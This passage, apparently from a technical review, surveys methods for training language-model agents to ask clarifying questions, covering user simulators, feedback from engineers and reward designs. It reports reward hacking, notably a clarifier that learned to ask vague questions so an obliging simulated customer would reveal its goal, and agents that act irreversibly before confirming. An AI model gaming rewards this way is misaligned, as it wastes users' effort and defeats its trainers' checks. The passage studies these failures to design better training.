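STAGPO's gain on τ²-bench is also not entirely clear. At 40% masking, the 2B model scored 40.6% with STAGPO and 24.0% with GRPO, but GRPO reached 39.6% when it began from the same supervised start as STAGPO. On this benchmark, STAGPO also gave partial credit for correct database changes in failed conversations.

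### From simulated users to people

All the customers in the masking experiments were simulated. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how the choice of simulator affects people who use the finished assistant. They trained the same 3-billion-parameter assistant several times with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a general-purpose model instructed to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people wrote in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Language-model judges scored each training conversation to provide the reward.

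In the test, 283 people wrote blog posts, creative pieces or personal statements. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better response at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time and over the one trained with the role-playing model 57.3% of the time.

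Testing with the training simulator would have hidden this failure. Training raised the assistant's score from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 when it was tested with the same role-playing user it had trained with. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the same assistant scored 72.9, and an assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5.

Using a larger model to play the user gave no significant gain on a benchmark of real requests, but using a larger fine-tuned simulator did help. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained assistant in 75.0% of comparisons, while the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter version did so in 68.4%.

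These results are for writing and general conversation without tools. Suh and colleagues measured the quality of the responses, not whether the assistant asked questions when it should have. On mathematics and coding requests, the choice between the two simulators made no significant difference. The study is a good reason to test trained assistants with people, but it doesn't show how a more realistic simulator would affect the questions a coding agent asks.

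*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* does test its assistant with people. In each of 456 sessions, one of 76 participants described a photograph to the assistant and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they wanted. The assistant then wrote a description for an image generator. The model trained with a simulated user who always replied produced images that matched the photograph significantly more closely than the untrained model's did, with fewer questions and in less time.

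Training with an unrealistically patient simulated user therefore still helped real people, who could stop at any moment. But the assistant asked a question at every turn until the person stopped, so the study tested its choice of questions, not its judgement about whether to ask. The user's manner may also have less effect on which details of a photograph matter than on how a customer-service conversation goes. Qian and colleagues also report some transfer from simulated to real users, but their study with people had only five participants.

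Phan and colleagues tried to make their simulated user difficult in the ways real users are. They trained it on human conversations and on 13 kinds of behaviour, including gradually changing the requirements and not cooperating when asked for clarification. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, and did better with each of nine unfamiliar test users. The ways people withhold information may teach an agent more than randomly masked sentences do, but all nine test users were language models.

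### Learning from real users' reactions

Developers whose agents already have users can train on what those users say, which could also correct mistakes in automatic grading. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people judged that 70.6% of the conversations the automatic check had marked as failures were successful, and that 33% of those it had passed were unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can miss errors in a database, so their verdicts aren't always right either.

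The Qwen team used such reactions in *The Verification Horizon*. They collected conversations between senior software engineers at their company and a coding assistant. Another model labelled each of the engineers' messages as a positive, neutral or negative reaction to the assistant's previous response. The data contain 125,528 task records. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Engineers seldom praised good work and usually just moved on to their next request.

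The team chose not to train a reward model on these labels, because an improving agent tends to exploit such a model's errors. They trained the assistant directly on the recorded conversations with a method called Span-KTO. A span *S* is the assistant's whole response to one request, and its score is

$$r(S)=\sum_{t\in S}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)\right]$$

where *y<sub>t</sub>* is a token in the response and π<sub>ref</sub> is the model before this training. The score shows how much more likely the response has become. Training raises it for responses that drew a positive reaction and lowers it for those that drew a negative one. The model simply imitates responses that drew a neutral reaction.

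Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, Span-KTO raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and on an internal software benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. On tasks the assistant failed to solve, a model rated the assistant's communication 26.5% higher. Giving the rejected responses no weight in ordinary fine-tuning made the results worse, so even those responses contained something useful to learn.

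These labels could make asking more attractive than it is under a pass-or-fail reward. If the assistant guesses that a cached price stays valid for a day and the engineer replies "No, an hour", the guess gets a negative label. If it asks first and the engineer answers "An hour", the reply doesn't judge the question, so the question would probably get a neutral label and the model would learn to imitate it. Misunderstandings accounted for 21.1% of the negative reactions, and a question might have prevented some of them. But an engineer who doesn't notice a wrong guess won't react negatively to it. The team's published behaviour scores also don't include how often the assistant asks.

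*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) takes a similar signal from a simulated user but scores answers differently. If the user reveals the information the agent requested, the agent's previous turn gets +1, the same as for a confirmation. If the user challenges the agent's solution or asks it to clarify, that turn gets −1. A successful question therefore earns credit immediately, whereas it would probably be neutral under the Qwen team's labels.

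*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) had earlier trained models on users' conversations and written feedback. Like the Qwen team, its researchers used a fixed set of recorded conversations, and they expect larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users. If the assistant in the recordings seldom asked questions, training has few questions to reinforce.

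## Paying the agent for asking

A pass-or-fail reward may be slow to teach an agent to ask, even when a simulated user answers every question. Suppose a task has four gaps, the agent must fill all of them to pass, and it finds each one 30% of the time. It fills all four in fewer than 1% of attempts, and about 94% of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. In those groups, an attempt with three good questions scores 0, the same as an attempt with none. When an attempt does pass, GRPO gives every step in it the same credit, including any wasted questions.

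Developers can instead reward the question itself. In the key-and-hammer puzzle, the chance of learning depended on how many groups contained a successful attempt that used the new action. If the model asks a useful question in one attempt in 100, and a tenth of those attempts succeed, about 40 of 5,000 groups contain a success that came from asking. If the useful question earns a reward whether or not the attempt succeeds, about 390 groups contain a question to reinforce. A bonus still can't reinforce a question that the model never asks, and it may teach the model to ask just to get the bonus. Sun and colleagues' PPP reward added only 0.05 for good questions, but other researchers have used much larger bonuses.

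### A bonus for each gap found

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on tasks from HIL-BENCH. They trained it separately on SQL and on software tasks, using 120 tasks for training and 30 for testing in each case. Their aim was to raise Ask-F1, the benchmark's score for the quality of an agent's questions. Because Ask-F1 gives little guidance as a single score at the end of an attempt, they used a simpler sum. On a task with *B* gaps, an agent that finds *g* of them and asks *w* irrelevant or repeated questions earns

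$$R = 0.3\,g - 0.1\,w + \frac{g}{B}$$

The agent earns nothing for completing the task.

If a question has probability *p* of finding a new gap, asking it raises the expected total of the first two terms when 0.3*p* exceeds 0.1(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 25%. On a task with four gaps, the last term adds another 0.25 for each gap found and lowers the threshold to about 15%. Across the ten released models on the benchmark's full leaderboard, the share of questions that were relevant ranged from 17% to 69%, so on such a task all ten would earn more reward by asking more, provided the extra questions found new gaps at the same rate.

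The sum can rank agents differently from Ask-F1. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks one relevant question and stops earns 0.55 and has an Ask-F1 of 40%. An agent that asks 20 questions and finds all four gaps earns 0.60 but has an Ask-F1 of 33%. A real user might well prefer the first agent, unless the other three gaps matter a lot.

According to Scale AI, training raised Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on SQL tasks and 17 on software tasks. For comparison, GPT-5.5 scores 27 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the SQL tasks and 12 higher on the software tasks. The trained model also passed more tasks, which makes sense because the tasks are nearly impossible without the missing facts. However, with 30 test tasks, one task changes the pass rate by more than three points.

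The model trained only on SQL also asked better questions on software tasks, and the model trained only on software improved on SQL. These gains were smaller than those from training on the same kind of task. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve by itself. The transfer is encouraging, but the two sets of tasks share the same question tool, the same agent program and, most importantly, the same density of gaps, with three to five in every task. A model could simply learn that something is always missing, which is true of every test task.

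The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the trained model asks needless questions when its instructions are complete. The reward would subtract 0.1 for each one, but no training task gave the model a chance to learn this. Suppose the model can't tell complete tasks from incomplete ones, and half its questions on incomplete tasks find a gap. With four gaps in each incomplete task, asking raises the average reward only if more than about 31% of tasks are incomplete. All tasks in HIL-BENCH are incomplete, whereas developers of ordinary coding environments try to remove incomplete tasks.

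Trinh and colleagues also don't report a run with the same question tool and a pass-or-fail reward. Their result shows that rewarding the agent for asking questions can work, but not that it is necessary.

### A bonus that changed nothing

*Not Every User Says It All* reports a much less successful attempt. The researchers had already trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on ToolWOZ booking tasks with fully audible customers. They trained it for 40 more steps with a bonus of 0.1 added to the task reward. In one version, the agent earned the bonus for any repair move, such as asking for missing information. In the other, it had to recover a value that the masking had hidden.

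On 100 held-out tasks, each version's success rate differed by less than two points from that of a control trained without a bonus, regardless of which simulated customer was used for testing. Neither version made repairs more often than the control did.

In the first version, between 25% and 37% of rollouts earned the bonus, but it gave only 6.6% of groups a training signal different from that of the task reward. In the second version, the figure was 1.9%. A bonus that every rollout in a group earns has no effect. On ToolWOZ, every rollout of a task loses the same sentences, which may have led the rollouts in a group to make similar repairs. In the first version, 36% of the bonuses also went to routine questions after the customer's opening message rather than to repairs.

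In HIL-BENCH, questions were the only source of reward, and each task needed several. In this experiment, the bonus was a tenth of the reward for success, the agent had already learned to handle bookings, and the run lasted only forty steps. The result doesn't show that bonuses for asking don't work, but a bonus clearly has to differ between attempts in a group.

The researchers also tried rewarding a 2-billion-parameter agent for noticing gaps in its information. Before each action, the agent wrote a note listing what it knew and what was missing, and a grader scored the note's accuracy. Within a group, this score had almost no correlation with success, so it mostly added noise. It reversed the sign of the advantage for 13% to 17% of rollouts, and the average training reward was 6.6 points below the control's by the end. The agent learned the note's format but not how to spot gaps, and the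 share of unseen details it listed as missing fell from 7% to 5%.

### Paying for the information in the reply

A flat bonus pays the same for a trivial fact as for a decisive one. Li and colleagues instead measure how much the user's reply helps a model predict the correct answer. If *h* is the conversation up to and including the question, *z* is the reply and *y* is the correct answer, the information gain is

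$$\text{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h, z) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid h)$$

where *P*<sub>ref</sub> comes from a frozen copy of the model. The reward is 0.3 times this gain, which they limit to between −0.5 and 2. A reply that doubles the probability of the correct answer has a gain of 0.69 and earns about 0.21. The training algorithm assigns this credit to the question itself, not to the whole rollout.

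An agent can't increase this reward by splitting one question into two, though it could double a flat per-question bonus that way. The agent gets the same total reward for one reply that raises the probability from 10% to 60% as for two replies that raise it first to 30% and then to 60%.

Information gain has no effect on attempts in which the model asks no question, so Li and colleagues add a second reward based on a label that marks each query as ambiguous or clear. This reward adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query and subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one. It also subtracts 0.3 for asking about a clear query, and gives no bonus for answering one directly. This reward alone favours asking when the model believes the query has more than a one in three chance of being ambiguous. Only 16% of the queries in PACIFIC, their main dataset of questions about financial tables, are ambiguous,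 so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best on this reward by never asking.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each combination of the two rewards. All four versions also earned a score between 0 and 1 for how closely their final answer matched the correct one:

| Rewards for asking | Asks about ambiguous queries | Asks about clear queries | Answer score | Answer score after asking |
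|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| Ambiguity bonus only | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Information gain only | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 | 0.733 |
| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 | 0.657 |

The ambiguity bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and information gain made the questions more useful. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the answer score after asking was close to zero without information gain.

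The best version still asks many needless questions. Clear queries outnumber ambiguous ones by about five to one, so if the test set has the same mix, roughly three in five of the queries it asks about are clear. On two unfamiliar sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NQ Open, it asked in 5.6% and 9.4% of cases, and its direct answers were about as accurate as the original model's. This is some evidence that it doesn't ask constantly. But the rate on NQ Open may be too low, because many questions from the same source are ambiguous.

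In this experiment, when the model in training scored its own questions instead of having a frozen model score them, it asked questions on only 23% of ambiguous queries, and its answer score after asking fell to 0.359.

### Vague questions to an obliging user

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to tool-using agents in τ-bench. They leave the agent unchanged and train a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model, the clarifier. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is the change in the average log-probability per token of the customer's full goal, or 0 if it stays silent.

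In one conversation, a customer wants to exchange a pair of sneakers and pay any difference with a gift card. The agent receives a reward of 0.65 for asking for the payment method, because the customer replies with the gift card number. If it asks whether the customer still wants the grey leather pair, it receives −0.05, because the answer only repeats what the customer has already said.

In early experiments, the clarifier learned to score more easily by repeatedly asking vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated customer was so cooperative that it responded to each one by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The reward measured what the reply revealed, which depended as much on the customer as on the question. Deng and colleagues fixed this by training with a stricter customer that answers vague questions with "No, that's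 all" or asks the clarifier to be more specific. They kept the ordinary customer for testing.

Trinh and colleagues guard against the same trick by having their question tool treat overly broad questions as irrelevant and reveal at most one gap per question.

With the stricter customer, training cut the number of questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. An agent working with the trained clarifier completed 18.3% of retail tasks, compared with 16.5% without a clarifier. On airline tasks, which training didn't include, the rate rose from 14.3% to 17.3%. Each gain amounts to about two tasks, but this agent had little room to improve, since it averaged only 18% when the customer stated the full goal at the start. The average over both sets of tasks rose for all five agents tested, from 23.6% to 27.3% overall. A clarifier trained on a language-model judge's ratings of its questions did equally well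 on retail tasks but reached only 8.0% on airline tasks.

Deng and colleagues' clarifier scored its own questions as it learned, and its reward rose steadily, even though the same arrangement failed for Li and colleagues. Freezing the scorer may therefore be safer but not always necessary.

Information gain has a more serious weakness for agents that can do damage. A request for confirmation usually brings the reply "yes", which adds almost no information about the goal, so the request earns a reward of about zero or slightly less. If developers trained the agent itself on this reward alone, it would have no reason to ask before deleting a database table that it was already fairly sure the user wanted gone. HIL-BENCH's reward has the same problem, because a request for approval doesn't match any listed gap and would lose the agent 0.1.

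A good question can also come too late. One airline customer wanted a cabin upgrade for up to $600 but did not make clear whether the limit applied to the upgrade or the total price. The clarifier asked which the customer meant, but only after the agent had made the upgrade without confirmation.

### Judging the question before anyone answers

Developers can also score a question without using the reply. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) train an 8-billion-parameter model called CLARITI, which writes all its questions about a software issue before a separate agent starts work. They chose not to use the agent's success as the reward because each set of questions would require a full run of up to 30 steps, and they couldn't tell from a failure which question was at fault.

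Another language model instead scores each set of questions in four stages:

1. The first score is the share of questions that the issue doesn't already answer.
2. The second is the share that are neither generic nor repetitive.
3. The third is the share that the user could answer, which means that the answer appears in the complete version of the issue.
4. The fourth is the average importance of the information requested.

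The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that fails one stage earns nothing and doesn't reach the next. The order prevents some easy tricks. If the issue states that a build fails with exit code 1, the question "What exit code does the build return?" is answerable, and only the first stage rejects it. A request for the software version is seldom redundant, so the second stage has to stop the model from asking for it everywhere.

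Vijayvargiya and colleagues set the importance weights by removing different kinds of information from issues and measuring how this affected an agent's success in 700 attempts. Error information has the highest weight, 0.34, and external references the lowest, 0.065. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this ranking is only approximate.

In a test on 250 underspecified issues, the agent resolved 22.4% without any answers and 41.6% with the complete issue. With CLARITI's questions it resolved 36.8%, which recovers three quarters of the loss from missing information. With GPT-5's questions it resolved 35.6%, only three issues fewer, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions to CLARITI's 3.0. CLARITI resolved only 24.2% after supervised fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

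Leaving out the answerability stage reduced the result to 24.4%, while leaving out importance reduced it to 32.0%. Questions that users can't answer therefore seem little better than no questions. However, the simulated user knows exactly what the complete issue contains, and a real user may know more or less.

CLARITI's reward has no explicit penalty for extra questions. A weak question lowers the average scores, but a second good question adds nothing. A model could therefore score well by asking one safe question and ignoring the other gaps, though the trained model didn't do this. As in HIL-BENCH, every issue in training and testing was missing information, so the results don't show how often CLARITI would ask questions about a complete issue.

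*SpeakRL* rewards a 7-billion-parameter model for both the form and the quality of its questions in booking conversations. The model gets up to 1 point for writing reasoning followed by a marked question, and partial credit if it omits the question. A language-model judge also rates the question for qualities such as relevance and specificity. Task success rose from 25.6% to 46.2%, although it wasn't part of the reward, and the average conversation shortened from 8.1 turns to 5.8.

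The format points are a poor guide to when a question is needed, because a turn without a question can't earn all of them. The researchers acknowledge that they don't penalize needless questions and that the model might exploit this elsewhere. The shorter conversations suggest that it didn't here, but training and testing used the same part of one dataset. The experiment also doesn't show that direct rewards for questions are the best method. Preference optimization reached 45.7% using pairs of conversations in which the agent asked and succeeded in one, and didn't ask and failed in the other.

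### Setting the bonus and the charge

| Design | What earns reward | What costs reward | How an agent could game it | Transfer tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinh and colleagues | 0.3 per gap found, plus the share of gaps found | 0.1 per irrelevant or repeated question | Assume that every task has gaps | SQL to software, and the reverse |
| *Not Every User Says It All* | 0.1 for a repair or a recovered value | Nothing | Ask routine questions that count as repairs | A different simulated customer, with no gain |
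| Li and colleagues | Information in the reply, and 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous query | 0.3 for asking about a clear query or not asking about an ambiguous one | Collect the 0.3 with a poor question | Two unfamiliar sets of factual questions |
| Deng and colleagues | Information about the user's goal | Any drop in the goal's predicted probability | Ask vague questions of an obliging user | Retail to airline tasks, and other agents |
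| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | Average quality of the questions | All reward, if the set fails a stage | Ask one safe question | Unfamiliar code repositories |
| *SpeakRL* | Correct format and judged quality | Nothing | Ask needless or repetitive questions | None |

If a relevant question earns *b* and an irrelevant one costs *k*, asking pays when the chance of relevance exceeds

$$\frac{k}{b+k}$$

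Developers could choose *b* and *k* to match what users will tolerate. If a user will accept two useless questions for each useful one, the threshold should be one third, and *k* should be half of *b*. This works only if relevance is a good measure of value. When the reward also includes task success, a useful answer already raises the expected reward, so the bonus counts the answer's value twice. Suppose an answer would raise the chance of passing by 0.01, but interrupting the user is as bad as lowering that chance by 0.02. The agent shouldn't ask, but a bonus of 0.3 for any relevant question would lead it to ask anyway.

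In principle, the bonus for asking should be a temporary aid while questions are still rare, and a trained agent should face only the drawbacks of asking and the benefit to the task. Developers could reduce the bonus during training, much as *CWM*'s developers removed their hints. None of these six papers describes trying this.

Even a small bonus can also have a large effect under GRPO, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four of eight attempts pass and one of those four also earns a bonus of 0.1, its advantage rises from +1 to about +1.14. If all eight attempts fail and one earns the bonus, its advantage is about +2.65, even though the question achieved nothing. Penalties are scaled the same way. If all eight attempts solve a complete task and one asks a needless question, a penalty of 0.1 gives that attempt an advantage of about −2.65. Including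 complete tasks in training could therefore strongly discourage needless questions, even with a small penalty.

### When nobody can reply

Users in these training environments reply whenever the agent asks a question. An agent trained this way might stop an overnight job at its first question and wait until morning, because it has never had to continue without an answer.

Developers could add episodes in which the agent learns at the start, or from the question tool, that nobody is available. The six designs would score a question in such an episode differently. Information gain would be zero or nearly zero, because there is no reply. HIL-BENCH's reward depends only on whether the question matches a listed gap, so the training system could give it without revealing the missing fact. It could also give Li and colleagues' ambiguity bonus, CLARITI's scores and *SpeakRL*'s ratings without revealing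 that fact. An agent could therefore get credit for identifying a gap even when nobody can fill it.

The agent also needs a reason to keep working after asking a question. Suppose it gets a reward of 0.3 for naming the missing cache duration and 1 for passing the tests. If the question ends the episode, the agent gets 0.3, the same as it can expect from guessing, so it has no reason to prefer finishing the work to leaving an unanswered question. If it can record the question and continue with a guess, it can expect 0.6. The user then finds a working cache in the morning, with a note that identifies the duration as a guess and shows where to change it.

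When a step is irreversible, such as deleting a table that may still be in use, the agent should leave it until somebody replies and do the rest of the work. To teach this, the reward for a wrong deletion has to be much lower than the reward for an unfinished task. None of the six designs makes that distinction. Deng and colleagues suggest that the agent or a separate controller should decide whether a question is permitted and worth the user's effort. Such a controller could hold questions while the user is away, but the agent would still have to recognise which steps can't be corrected afterwards.
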